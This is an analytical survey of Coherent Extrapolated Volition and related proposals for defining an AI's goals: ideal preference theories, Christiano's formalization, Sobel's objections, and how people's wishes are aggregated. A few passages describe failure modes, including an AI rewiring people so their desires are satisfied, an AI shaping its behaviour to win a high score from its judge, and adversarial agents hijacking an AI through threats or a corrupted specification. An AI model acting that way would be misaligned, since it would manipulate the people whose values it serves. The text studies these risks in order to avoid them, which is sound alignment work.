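Muehlhauser and Helm collected evidence that people often can't say what they want, which is a problem for the natural approach of asking them and writing down the answers. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked for his reasons. Very few of the men noticed the swap, and those who didn't readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Some praised her smile, although the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn.

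Another example was a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres could not communicate. Researchers showed the word "walk" only to his right hemisphere, and he got up and left. When they asked why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word, that he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that people often infer their own desires from what they do, much as they infer other people's, and often get their own wrong.

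They thought moral judgements were no easier to explain, and cited studies in which these judgements varied with whether people felt clean or were exposed to an unpleasant smell too faint to notice.

The evidence is uneven. The men in the photograph experiment had little at stake, and a man who misremembers which stranger he preferred may still know that he wants his children to live. Researchers have struggled to replicate some of the findings about cleanliness and disgust. Another study cited by Muehlhauser and Helm, on pleasant smells, concerned helpfulness and task performance rather than moral judgement.

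Danaher also wasn't sure that the psychological findings strengthened the case against simple instructions. He had a point, because "Minimise suffering" goes wrong in the thought experiment even if everyone knows what they want. The findings matter more for methods that rely on people's own reports, including the surveys and discussions that Goertzel and Pitt favoured.

They also make extrapolation harder, because the AI can't just take a person's word for where to start. Arbital addresses this by adding to the definition that extrapolated people would know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or a better ability to change themselves. This gives the AI a target, but the AI still has to find out what a person with perfect self-knowledge would discover.

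### Ideal preference theories

Muehlhauser and Helm drew the more hopeful conclusion that if people's present values are accidental, complicated and partly hidden from them, then perhaps an AI should not be built around those values.

They pointed to second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, which Yudkowsky had also built into CEV. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. After a brain injury, Ryan no longer desires his wife, but he wishes he did.

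These wishes suggest aiming instead at the values people would have under better conditions. Philosophers call accounts based on such values ideal preference theories, or full-information theories. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended these theories as a promising basis for machine ethics and treated CEV as one of them.

Like Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Helm wanted extrapolation to leave room for moral progress. They also hoped it would simplify a person's wishes and remove contradictions among them. They thought it might bring different people's wishes closer together, too. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their desires might converge somewhat.

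Johnny and Abir might also not converge. Johnny may have valued the singing and the company, and Abir the discipline of daily prayer, so they could still want different things after losing their beliefs. This is the ontology problem from Mijic's list. Simplicity also has a drawback, because people may be sorry to lose values that look like accidents of culture.

Ideal preference theories also tell the machine to satisfy desires, so they too have to avoid the failure in the table. CEV may avoid it because Arbital's version refers to the wishes of humans who exist now. If the AI takes its target from those people's wishes before it changes anything, it gains nothing by rewiring people later, unless their extrapolated selves would want that. The order of these steps therefore matters a great deal, and "satisfy people's ideal preferences" doesn't specify it.

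As a concrete first step, Muehlhauser and Helm proposed using neuroscience to predict when habit overrides deliberation, so that researchers could recover people's deliberate preferences. Neuroscientists distinguish a habitual system in the brain, which repeats whatever worked before, from a deliberate one, which plans towards goals. A woman who sets off for the lake on Saturday and absent-mindedly drives to her office has used both. Her behaviour looks inconsistent, but she may have deliberately preferred the lake all along. Earlier researchers had treated inconsistent choices as random departures from a person's true preferences, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal would treat some of them as predictable effects of habit.

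This would be useful for the woman in the car. But suppose a soldier has calculated that he ought to shoot a prisoner, and finds that he can't. If his reluctance comes from the habitual system, it counts as interference under this method, though many people would say it was the best thing about him. Muehlhauser and Helm expected people to side with their deliberate system on reflection, but a brain scan can't confirm what people would side with on reflection.

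They presented this as only a preliminary step. Most of Mijic's questions from 2010 remained open. Muehlhauser and Helm also asked whether a computer could carry out the extrapolation in practice, and how bad the results would be if the extrapolation were slightly wrong.

*Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* was a post inviting comments on the chapter. One reader complained that the draft spent a long time on the problem and very little on what a solution would look like. Another was delighted that the Institute finally had a good introductory article and thought it might now attract mainstream academics. Both reactions are reasonable, because the meta-level presentation clearly showed machine ethicists how CEV related to their own methods but did not make the procedure more exact.

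### Does going up a level avoid moral commitments?

Danaher asked whom Muehlhauser and Helm meant by "we" when they discussed programming an AI to want what we want. If they meant all living humans, the AI would adopt people's violent and self-destructive goals along with their other goals. If they meant some better group, somebody would have to choose its members. Danaher raised this objection to the simple proposal that Muehlhauser and Helm were criticising, but it also applies to Tarleton's version, because an AI can't discover what "we" would want on reflection until someone has decided who "we" includes.

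The conditions of reflection also involve moral choices. Anthony's wish to care about others would improve him by most people's standards. But a prison guard might pity his prisoners and wish he didn't, because he thinks pity is a weakness. A rule that gives people the desires they want to have would remove his pity. More knowledge might change his mind, but "pity is a weakness" is not a factual error like Fred's belief about the diamond. To protect the guard's pity, a designer has to decide which wishes about oneself deserve respect, and allowing the pity to be removed is also a moral choice.

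A broader reason to doubt that CEV stands above the moral theories is that Muehlhauser and Helm classed extrapolation among theories of desire satisfaction, which are themselves theories of what is good. Reducing Suffering's *Machine ethics and preference utilitarianism* more openly recommends such a theory, defending the fulfilment of preferences against alternatives as the most plausible account of the moral good for machines to promote. Someone who thinks cruelty to animals is wrong whatever humans want would not find CEV neutral, because animals would count only as far as the extrapolated humans cared about them.

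A defender can reply that CEV needs much less moral agreement than a complete moral theory does. Two people in a lawsuit can accept the same court without agreeing on who should win. Similarly, a utilitarian and a Kantian might both accept a process that takes everyone's considered views into account, and each might expect to do well out of it. Such a process is not morally neutral, but it settles far fewer moral questions in advance than a complete theory does.

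*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) makes a similar trade-off on a small scale. Its hybrid method for matching donors with patients uses the public's views on which patient features are morally relevant, so that programmers don't have to choose them arbitrarily. The paper describes this as introducing "some minimal theory". That description also fits CEV, although the theory is less minimal when the system may decide everyone's future and not only who receives a kidney.

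The defender can also point out that CEV may revise itself, so the builders' first choice of group and conditions need not be final. This defense works only if a bad starting point tends to correct itself, and it may not.

Suppose a village has 60 landowners and 140 people without land. The builders ask only the landowners whether to include the rest. After careful reflection, 45 say no and 15 say yes, so the landowners remain in charge. If the builders had asked everyone, and all 140 of the landless had said yes, the vote would have been 155 to 45 for including everyone. In both cases, the group consulted votes to keep the decision with that same group. Reflection might have made the landowners more generous, but if it didn't, nothing in the procedure would show the builders that they had begun with the wrong group. Yudkowsky chose to begin with all of humanity. Many people would agree with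 him, but he had to make that choice before any extrapolation could guide it.

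## Could the extrapolation be defined more precisely?

A programmer couldn't build CEV even if everyone agreed on whose wishes an AI should consult, because nobody had said exactly how to get from a person's present wishes to the extrapolated ones. Between 2010 and 2012, several people who accepted the idea of extrapolation tried to define it or argued about what would have to be worked out first.

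In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), by Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, Yudkowsky used a chess example to describe the kind of precision he wanted. Suppose a philosophy student tells you that your chess program should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed moves that won't later turn out to be bad. This is correct, but you can't program it. You need something like a test that a computer can apply to any position to see whether a player has won. With that test, you can define the best move by searching through every possible continuation of the game. No computer could finish the search, but you would know what your faster methods should approximate.

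For CEV, Yudkowsky sketched a procedure along these lines:

1. The AI observes a person and builds a model that accurately predicts the person's decisions.
2. Within the model, it separates what the person ultimately values from what the person believes about the world.
3. It replaces those beliefs with its own, more accurate ones, and runs the model again.

If Ann is about to drink a glass of bleach that she thinks is water, the model from step 1 predicts that she will drink it. Once the AI corrects her beliefs in the model, the model predicts that she will ask for water instead. The AI might then run the model for longer, give it accurate knowledge of itself, and perhaps let it choose some changes to itself.

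This is much more definite than the "something complicated" of 2004. It works well when Ann lacks a single fact, but it is less helpful when she needs to become wiser, because deciding what counts as an education already requires some idea of wisdom. In *Criticisms of CEV request for links*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader said that if people told him they didn't care about defeating death, he would send them to LessWrong to learn better reasoning and then ask them again. Another replied that somebody else would send them to church. The first reader suggested that the AI could try both, but someone who goes to church first may view LessWrong differently from someone who goes to LessWrong first.

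### Learning what Pac-Man wants

Step 2 is difficult even for very simple agents. An example came up in 2011, after Muehlhauser published a post urging more work on the metaethics of Friendly AI. Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. He argued that advanced AI had suddenly made these questions urgent, and that philosophers needed to approach them with the precision of AI researchers. He asked, for instance, whether an AI should extrapolate human values or look for all the "reasons for action" that exist, including any that don't come from human brains.

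Yudkowsky asked how a computer program would list all the reasons for action. Muehlhauser had no procedure to offer and replied that he had only meant the suggestion as an example. He said he still considered CEV the most promising approach, though he wasn't confident in it. Yudkowsky thought that he had largely settled the metaethics and that the main open question was how to construct an extrapolated volition from "the giant mess that is a human mind".

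One reader proposed starting with Pac-Man, who eats dots and fruit in a maze while ghosts chase him. Researchers could watch him play many games, work out rules that predict his moves, and ask what he would do if he knew where the ghosts were going. Another reader suggested comparing him with agents that move at random. Whatever happens more often in Pac-Man's games than in theirs is probably something he likes. Forcing him to choose between two things he likes would help show which he values for its own sake.

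Suppose Pac-Man has run from ghosts in a thousand games. He may want to stay alive and believe that ghosts kill him, or he may simply hate ghosts. Either motive would explain every move he has made. Now suppose some ghosts are harmless, but he has never discovered this. If he only wants to stay alive, a better-informed Pac-Man would walk past a harmless ghost to reach some fruit. If he hates ghosts, he would still run. His past behaviour is therefore consistent with opposite extrapolations, and another thousand games of the same kind would not show which is correct.

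An AI could prefer the simpler account, but people's values may not be simple. It could also look inside the brain, which would provide far more evidence than a list of moves. That would help only if the brain keeps values and beliefs separate enough for the AI to tell them apart. The readers also wanted to try a Pac-Man who has wishes about his own wishes, or whose goals change when he hears a moral argument. Those additions would make him more like the people CEV is about, but also harder to interpret.

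### A theory of preference first

Some people concluded that researchers were trying to define extrapolation too early. A response to Muehlhauser's post mentioned Will Newsome, another participant in these discussions, who had raised some common worries about CEV and proposed "computational axiology" instead. Axiology is the philosophical study of value, so the name suggests a theory of value stated in terms of computations.

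A participant in the discussion of the 2011 reading list for CEV research made a similar argument. They worried that people working on CEV would spend many hours designing a clever extrapolation procedure, when the idea was at the wrong level of abstraction for such work. The participant thought a much more thorough account of what a preference is had to come first, and suggested thinking of preferences as bounded, overlapping computations that physical things carry out only approximately.

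The comment didn't explain these terms, but each one raises a difficulty. A chess player may prefer one move after ten seconds and another after ten minutes. If her preference is the result of a bounded computation, a theory has to specify how long to let the computation run. A shopkeeper who adds up bills in his head carries out addition only approximately, because he sometimes forgets to carry a digit. He clearly doesn't prefer wrong totals, but when someone's choices are inconsistent, it is much harder to tell a mistake from a value. The same circuits in a parent's brain may contribute both to love for a child and to a wish to control the child, so an AI that strengthened one might change the other.

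These difficulties all affect step 2 of Yudkowsky's procedure, so the participant was right that it depends on a theory nobody had. But researchers can't tell from the argument how good a theory of preference must be before they can return to extrapolation. The participant also admitted that they might be underestimating how much people could learn from informal models.

One participant in the same discussion argued that an AI that extrapolates people's wishes should take into account any objection to CEV they can think of, because the reasoning behind it is already in their brains. Another replied that this holds only if CEV works as intended, which is the point in dispute. Whoever designed the procedure may have designed the wrong one, so its supporters have to explain why it would account for a given objection, and they can't do that without specifying the procedure.

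Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often wrote about Friendly AI, had suggested considering whether people could specify volition "manually" before anyone built the AI. This would at least let them inspect the specification while they could still change it.

### Christiano's exact definition

The most exact definition of the period is in Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), which proposed letting a hypothetical person do the difficult thinking and making the AI's goal depend on that person's conclusion. This avoids separating anyone's values from their beliefs. Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity, and CEV is another example.

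Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, built his definition in three stages. In a simplified form, they work as follows.

**Pick out a person.** The builders collect a large amount of data about one woman, recording what she perceives ($x_i$) and how she responds ($y_i$). They then define a mathematical model of her. One way to do this is to choose the shortest program that reproduces all the data:

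$$M = \arg\min_{p}\,\{\,|p| : p(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$. A list of the recorded responses would also reproduce the data, but with enough data it becomes far longer than a program that captures how she thinks.

The definition places $M$ in an imaginary setting $T$, where she has as much time as she needs and a computer far more powerful than any real one. She can study ethics, test ideas in simulations, or create copies of herself to check her work.

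**Use her answer.** She eventually writes down a utility function, which gives each possible history of the world a score. The AI's utility function $U$ is whatever she writes:

$$U = \text{Output}(M, T)$$

The AI then chooses the action that it expects to lead to the highest score.

Nobody can carry out these instructions, because the imaginary computer could not exist and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest program for arbitrary data. But a definition can be exact even if nobody can compute the result. The number of primes below $10^{1000}$ has a definite last digit, even if nobody ever finds it. Similarly, every chess position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. Players don't know which applies to most positions, but they do know that giving away a queen is usually a bad idea.

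The AI would treat $U$ in the same way. It could guess, without running the process, that a kind and sensible woman who had thought for a thousand years would give a very low score to a world in which everyone is dead. It could improve its guesses by studying people. Guessing also reduces one of Yudkowsky's worries from 2004, that simulations of people might become conscious, because the AI would not have to simulate the woman in full. It might still do so, however, to make its guesses very accurate.

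Guessing brings back a problem that CEV had tried to handle. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the AI is sure the woman would give 0.6 to a plan to cure diseases and change little else. She would give a second plan, to rebuild society on some exotic design, a 1 if she approved of it after reflection and a 0 if she did not. If the AI thinks approval has a 10% chance, the exotic plan has an expected score of 0.1, so the AI cures diseases. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7, so it rebuilds society. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to demand much more certainty before steering everyone into one narrow future. The woman could make the AI somewhat more cautious by scoring the modest plan at 0.9, but only if she thinks of doing so.

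Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, his definition was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI pursuing it without any caveats would not *obviously* produce terrible results. He did not call it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. None of the simple goals that Muehlhauser and Helm tested on their Golem Genie met even this modest standard.

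### How an exact definition can go wrong

The formula for $M$ may pick out something other than the woman. If the builders record her through a camera, the shortest program might describe the whole system of woman, camera and cable. Such a program would give the right answers about the recordings, but its answers might be very strange once the definition placed it in an imaginary room without a camera.

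Some of the errors could be deliberate. Four months before proposing the definition, Christiano (2011) examined in *Hazards for formal specifications* how attempts to specify a human with measures of simplicity can fail. The shortest description of the data might be a program that simulates an entire universe and then points to one place in it. If intelligent beings in that universe realise that someone will use the output, they could interfere with it for their own purposes. A different measure of simplicity may remove one of these problems, but finding a measure that removes them all looks much harder.

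More data would help with accidental errors, since the wrong programs would make more wrong predictions, but it would not help much against deliberate interference. A being that wanted to mislead the AI could reproduce all the data correctly and change only the final answer.

Even with the right woman, the deliberation could go wrong. She might become lonely, obsessed or insane. Her computer is also dangerous. If she asks it to search every possible thousand-page essay for the most convincing account of ethics, she will get the essay that is best at convincing her, which may not be true. She could avoid such searches, bring in simulated friends, and have fresh copies of herself review each decision. These precautions are sensible, but she has to think of them while she is still sane, and her copies share her blind spots.

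Another difficulty arises if the definition asks her for a single number instead of a utility function. With unlimited computing power, she might work out what the AI will do and base her number on that. The AI could then choose its behaviour so that she gives a high number. She could prevent this by never looking at the AI's behaviour, but she would then have to judge without knowing what the AI did.

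*An argument against indirect normativity*, a later LessWrong thread, included a discussion of blackmail. If an AI reasons about threats from distant agents, one of them might gain control of it by threatening to bring about something it considers dreadful. One commenter did not think Christiano's approach was on the right track, but pointed out that this objection applies to many AI designs, whether or not they get their goals indirectly, because the fault lies in how the AI makes decisions.

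Christiano later considered handing over some of those questions as well. In *Indirect decision theory*, he looked at having an AI maximise a score for its available actions, $U'(a)$, rather than for the resulting world, $U(w)$. The judge's reflection could then cover how to make decisions as well as which outcomes are good. He had not yet ruled out people delegating decision theory to an AI in this way, but he was unsure whether scoring actions would be a satisfactory replacement for scoring worlds.

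Christiano's 2012 construction supplies the exact definition that the 2004 essay lacked. It settles Yudkowsky's questions about how much knowledge to add, for how long and in what order, because the woman decides all of these for herself. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a later LessWrong post, says nobody can be sure whether CEV's repeated extrapolation converges on one result. Christiano's process doesn't need the woman's views to converge, because it uses whatever she finally writes down. But it leaves the difficult part to her without specifying what good reflection consists of, and the builders still have to choose her.

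### Would a better-informed self give good advice?

Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether a person's extrapolated self would be a good judge of what that person should have, a question that an exact formula can't answer. They considered only one person at a time and called this version *personal CEV*. They thought finding humanity's extrapolated wishes might require at least partly solving the problem for individuals. Philosophers had already studied that problem in the ideal preference theories that Muehlhauser and Helm recommended.

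Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a man's future good might be what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of the actions open to him. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton later proposed their own versions. The simplest form of the idea has a flaw. If you want to see a film, you ought to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of you already knows and has no desire to look it up. Several philosophers therefore asked what the informed version would *advise* you to do. Connie Rosati named these views ideal advisor theories.

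Muehlhauser and Williamson saw one important difference between ideal advisor theories and CEV. Most ideal advisor theories define what it *is* for something to be valuable to you, so a single clear counterexample damages them. Personal CEV is a method for *finding out* what is valuable to you, and it only has to be accurate enough for the AI to produce what Yudkowsky called "a Nice Place to Live".

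Treating CEV as a method helps with an objection that a reader raised to Yudkowsky's metaethics in 2011. If "right" means whatever people's extrapolated wishes agree on, then the word refers to nothing if they don't agree. If CEV is only a method, disagreement just means that the method failed to find an answer. But another reader thought that Muehlhauser and Williamson had part of the contrast backwards. A good theory of what a heap of sand is should be vague, because heaps are vague, whereas a procedure has to return a definite result. That seems right, so CEV's designers still have to be precise even if it is a method.

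### Sobel's objections

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel published four objections to ideal advisor theories, and Muehlhauser and Williamson tried each of them on personal CEV.

Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that your informed self would change its mind over time. Informed Ana at thirty might advise her to move abroad, and informed Ana at seventy might advise her to stay near her family. Choosing one age looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh them. Goertzel had raised a similar problem about the many possible future Freds, but Sobel's objection applies even if Ana has only one possible future.

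Two of the objections concern experience. Sobel argued that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent forty years as a nun can't then learn what it is like to be a rock musician who was never a nun. The most plausible solution he could find was amnesia, in which the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on, and finally gets all the memories back.

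But remembering a life is different from living it. The nun's peace of mind may look like boredom to someone who also remembers being a musician, a soldier and a gambler. The process might also drive the adviser insane. You could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but anyone who did might be too unlike you to judge what is good for you.

Finally, the adviser might decide that you would be better off dead. Being used to a perfect mind, it might see your life as you would see your own after a severe brain injury. Its advice would then reflect how far you fall below its standard, even if your life is good.

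### A parliament of one person's selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson proposed a parliament, an idea they took from Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of Ana, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths. Some of them join the parliament, where they vote and trade with one another.

Here is an invented parliament with three members. The numbers show how much each member cares about two proposals, with leaving things as they are set at zero.

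| Member | Move abroad | Give up painting |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at 30 | +1 | −5 |
| Ana at 50 | +1 | +1 |
| Ana at 70 | −5 | +1 |

Without trades, both proposals pass by two votes to one, even though each is terrible for one member. Ana at 30 can offer to vote against moving if Ana at 70 votes for painting. Both proposals then fail, and each Ana ends up with 0 instead of −4. Each needs to know only that the deal suits her, so neither has to compare her feelings with the other's.

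However, Ana at 50 can now make a better offer. If she votes for painting and Ana at 30 goes back to supporting the move, each of them gets +1. Ana at 70 is left with −5, so she has a reason to propose another deal. The bargaining could continue indefinitely unless the rules make some deals binding, and those rules would then help determine what Ana "really" wants. The result also depends on which versions of Ana are included. If the AI adds two more who think like Ana at 50, the three of them have a majority of three to two on both questions, and no deal between the other two can change the outcome.

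The parliament therefore deals with the "too many voices" objection in one sense, because it provides a way to get one answer from many selves. Muehlhauser and Williamson said they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided. A reader asked why anyone should accept a parliament of one person's selves when nobody accepts a parliament of different people as the final way to compare *their* well-being. The fairest reply is that Ana would be using her parliament's decision as evidence about her values, not as a definition of them.

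The two objections about amnesia don't apply directly, because no member has to live several lives. But the difficulty that led Sobel to propose amnesia remains. If you can judge some lives only by living them, no member can compare them all, and the musician and the nun will both vote on lives they don't understand. Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledged this, but hoped that the members might collectively know enough. They also pointed out that if most possible paths drive Ana insane, a random selection would produce mostly insane voters. And if the simulations have to be very accurate, the members may be conscious beings to whom the builders have moral obligations.

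They accepted that the "better off dead" objection probably keeps its force. Yudkowsky had an answer based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. People typically feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose Ana's life rates 50, an improved life would rate 60, and her adviser's rates 100. To Ana, the improvement is a gain of 10. If losses count double, her adviser sees her present life as a loss of 100 and the improved one as a loss of 80. An adviser who treats death as neither a gain nor a loss would rank death above both lives.

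Yudkowsky argued that judgements of this kind already contradict one another, because experimenters can use them to make people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A procedure that turns a human mind into consistent goals must therefore replace them with judgements about the outcomes themselves. The adviser would also keep an accurate model of the original Ana, so it would know that she would feel joy at the improvement. This is a strong answer if the replacement is possible, but someone still has to decide which judgements about outcomes best represent a person who thinks in gains and losses.

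Another reader thought that an adviser with such a wonderful life would recommend raising Ana to its own level rather than killing her. The builders would know how, because they had created the adviser. This reply removes the worst advice, though Ana may not want to become someone so different.

Yudkowsky questioned whether living a life always makes you a better judge of it. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and he didn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. He preferred an adviser that judges possible lives by his *present* values, including how much he now cares about having his future desires fulfilled. He admitted that this only moves Sobel's problem to building the adviser, which must care about Ana's future selves without simply adopting their desires. He also had no good idea how an adviser could value conscious experiences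 without having any itself.

Muehlhauser and Williamson offered a possible way to handle disagreement within one person, but did not specify the extrapolation that creates the members. They noted that an extrapolated self is reached by starting with the actual person and adding changes or experiences, while a philosopher can give an idealised self any qualities, such as unlimited speed of thought. Yudkowsky suspected that giving a messy but accurate model of a human mind more knowledge and running it for longer would not be enough to turn it into one consistent set of goals.

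### Could anyone test the result?

LessWrong users later discussed testing an extrapolation procedure before giving it any power. Researchers would run it on volunteers, secretly record its predictions of what they would decide in serious moral situations, and then see whether the volunteers made or endorsed those decisions.

This could catch a procedure that misreads people's present values. It would have helped with Pac-Man's ghosts if researchers could have shown him a harmless one. It becomes less useful as the extrapolation goes further. If a volunteer is appalled by the result, the procedure may have failed, or it may have correctly found a wish that she would need years of reflection to recognise. She is more likely to approve of a shorter extrapolation, but it also preserves more of her present mistakes.

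## Whose wishes should count, and how should they be combined?

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed starting from every living human and giving nobody extra votes, not even the programmers. But he did not want a plain majority vote. In his example, 60% of humanity have a minor, muddled preference, and the strong, unmuddled preference of another 10% might counter it.

If the weighting is simple multiplication, each person in the 10% has to count at least six times as much as each person in the 60%. But Yudkowsky gave no formula, and his essay doesn't explain how to measure the strength of a preference or how much to discount a muddled one. Because of this gap, the commenter who called the outcome undefined in 2011 considered CEV only a partial plan.

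Yudkowsky had clearer reasons for including everyone. Critics had asked about a man called Dennis, who thinks it's only fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky asked them whose wishes he should follow instead, but said he would delete their names from the advice before reading it. People who couldn't nominate themselves would have little reason to nominate Dennis. Arbital similarly defends including everyone as about the least "jerky" thing a programmer can do. Yudkowsky also hoped that people would have less motive to fight over an AI that counted everyone's wishes.

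He considered giving each person a separate AI-assisted future but rejected it as a starting point, because separate individuals would have no way to change the rules between them, while a collective process could later decide to let everyone go their own way. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated a six-month-old alone might produce a very intelligent infant rather than an adult, because nothing in the infant's mind points towards adulthood.

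Yudkowsky admitted that under the collective process, a bloc of 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Christian Rovner, a reader, was uncomfortable that nothing ruled this out. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. If the result was intolerable, the programmers could try extrapolating an idealised human instead, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow them about three tries, though by the second they would be choosing whose wishes counted.

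### Three decisions that come first

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the problem into three decisions: whose views count (*standing*), how the AI finds out what those views are (*measurement*), and how it combines them (*aggregation*). Baum argues that each is an ethical decision and that designers can't leave any of them to the AI, because it needs the answers before it can consult anybody. Women's suffrage in the United States raised a similar problem, because men voted on whether women should have the vote.

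Deciding whose wishes count is difficult even among humans. About a quarter of them are under 15, and most democracies would exclude them from voting. Future generations may vastly outnumber the living, but they have no present wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky wanted to begin with humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. Baum illustrates the risk of leaving animals out with factory farms run by robots that learn their values only from humans. The robots might treat the animals even worse than people do today if they reflect the managers' priorities and replace farmhands who feel some sympathy for them.

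### A trillion copies of one man

In June 2010 Wei Dai wrote a very short story about a villain who exploits the rule that every human counts. The story is set in 2045, a week before the Singularity Institute is due to run CEV. Dr. Evil has lost the race to build AI, but he can scan his brain and run it as an upload, a computer program. He can make a trillion copies of himself, and each copy would count if uploads count as people.

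Dr. Evil has storage for only a few hundred full uploads. But a computer can store one copy in full and only the differences for the rest, so near-identical copies take up very little room. He gives each copy a unique experience to make it harder to dismiss them all as one person. Suppose an upload takes a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and he has room for 300. After storing one full copy, he has 299 petabytes left for the differences. Divided among a trillion copies, that is about 299 kilobytes each, roughly the size of a small photograph.

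If nine billion other people are alive, their share of the count is

$$\frac{9 \times 10^{9}}{9 \times 10^{9} + 10^{12}} \approx 0.9\%$$

Giving stronger wishes more weight, as Yudkowsky allows, would not stop Dr. Evil's copies from outweighing ordinary people. If each wish is multiplied by its strength, each ordinary person would have to count about 111 times as much as a copy, and Dr. Evil's wishes are presumably already strong and settled.

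One reader thought Dr. Evil's copies would conflict, since each would want to be the ruler. That would stop their wishes from cohering, but the wishes would still cohere if every copy just wanted the world arranged to Dr. Evil's taste. Another reader hoped that extrapolation would reform him. It might, but then everyone's safety would depend on his extrapolated wishes being good.

Readers proposed several repairs:

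- **Count similar minds as one.** The copies would get roughly one vote between them, but so would any large group of ordinary people who think alike. One reader compared this to an election with one vote per party, where a handful of cranks have nearly as much say as the Democrats.
- **Weight minds by their speed.** Slow uploads would count for little. Anyone who could afford faster hardware would count for more.
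- **Weight minds by their hours of unique experience.** If nine billion people have lived 30 years each on average, they have 270 billion years between them. A trillion copies with one new hour each have about 114 million years, or 0.04% of that. Dr. Evil would need to give every copy about 99 days to draw level, which his slow machines can't do. But a seventy-year-old would count for seven times as much as a ten-year-old.
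- **Count all possible humans.** Wei Dai replied that somebody would have to define a human mind. If the designers pick a typical mind and include everything close to it, their choice of the typical mind determines the result. If they use the average of existing minds, Dr. Evil can shift the average.
- **Use the population at an earlier date.** There were no uploads in 2000. But one commenter asked why 2000 was fairer than 1900, since some groups had grown much faster than others in between.
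- **Let moral philosophers set the weights.** The AI would extrapolate a small panel of them first. Another reader asked who would choose the panel, and suggested a still smaller panel for the purpose.

Weighting by experience handles the story best, but only until computers get faster. The problem can also arise without bad intent. If hardware becomes cheap, honest uploads with unusual values could become the majority simply because they are easy to copy. Baum sees the same dilemma with AIs that deserve standing. If they count equally, they can outweigh humanity, but excluding them for that reason resembles how South Africa's white minority excluded the black majority.

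Wei Dai had begun to suspect that preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, was seriously wrong. He thought CEV rested on it, so he was not really asking for a patch. A reader objected that CEV is a procedure and that preference utilitarianism is the kind of theory it might produce. Wei Dai agreed that they weren't identical, but he thought both give people what they want and give individuals equal weight, which is enough for Dr. Evil to exploit either one.

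### Would a small group be enough?

By extrapolating only her own wishes, a builder could prevent Dr. Evil from winning the vote by copying himself. If she cares about other people, her extrapolated self presumably will too. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* describes the basic requirement as capturing the full values of at least one human brain, because leaving out even a small part could be disastrous. One brain might be enough to meet that requirement, so the case for including everyone has to rest on something else, such as fairness or the risk of choosing someone with bad values.

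Readers argued about this in 2012 under a LessWrong post by Phil Goetz, who opposed building an AI around human values. Goetz had modelled value systems as neural networks that store preferences. When he averaged the parameters of many networks, the result had more internal conflict than any of the originals. This is a reason not to average values literally, but it may not apply to Yudkowsky's AI, which was supposed to act only where wishes cohere. Goetz also thought some values can't be satisfied for everybody, such as the wish to be homecoming queen. A reader answered with the economist David Friedman's point that status need not be scarce, since people can rank themselves by different standards.

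One participant wanted to extrapolate only the wishes of the AI team, or of a group like LessWrong's readers. He argued that these people care what happens to humanity, so if extrapolation works at all, their extrapolated wishes will include respect for everyone else's. A small group of similar people would also agree on more, which would give the AI more to act on.

His opponent accepted that using a trusted team's extrapolated wishes would be safer than using all of humanity's, but saw a contradiction in the argument. If the two sets of wishes were closely alike, choosing the team would gain nothing, so anyone who thought the team safer must expect humanity's wishes to include something repugnant. The team's "respect" for outsiders would then be weaker than a vote, because the team could withdraw it whenever it disagreed with them.

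This objection is persuasive, but it can be partly answered. A small group might be safer because the AI could model a few people more accurately, even if everyone's true extrapolated wishes were the same. But outsiders would have to trust the team about that. Yudkowsky considered letting the combined extrapolated wishes of the Singularity Institute's donors veto the whole process, but not control its details. These wishes might be weighted by the share of income each donor had given or by some other measure of effort.

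Another participant defended including everyone with a more modest version of CEV. Write $V(P)$ for the extrapolated wishes of person $P$. The boldest claim is that $V(P)$ is the same for every living person. If it isn't, the AI could still act on whatever they all share:

$$Y = \bigcap_{P} V(P)$$

Suppose Ann and Ben's extrapolated wishes both include preventing extinction and banning torture, but Ann wants to live for centuries and Ben wants to die naturally. If we add Carl, who wants to prevent extinction and live for centuries but doesn't mind torture, the only wish all three share is to prevent extinction. Adding more people can shorten the list of shared wishes but can't lengthen it.

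The opponent expected almost none of people's wishes to survive being combined. An AI that only prevented extinction would not intervene if half of humanity murdered the other half. The defender accepted this, because he saw no moral basis for the AI to take sides if the killers would still want to kill after it had corrected every factual mistake in their reasoning. Most people would probably consider that a good reason to reject the scheme.

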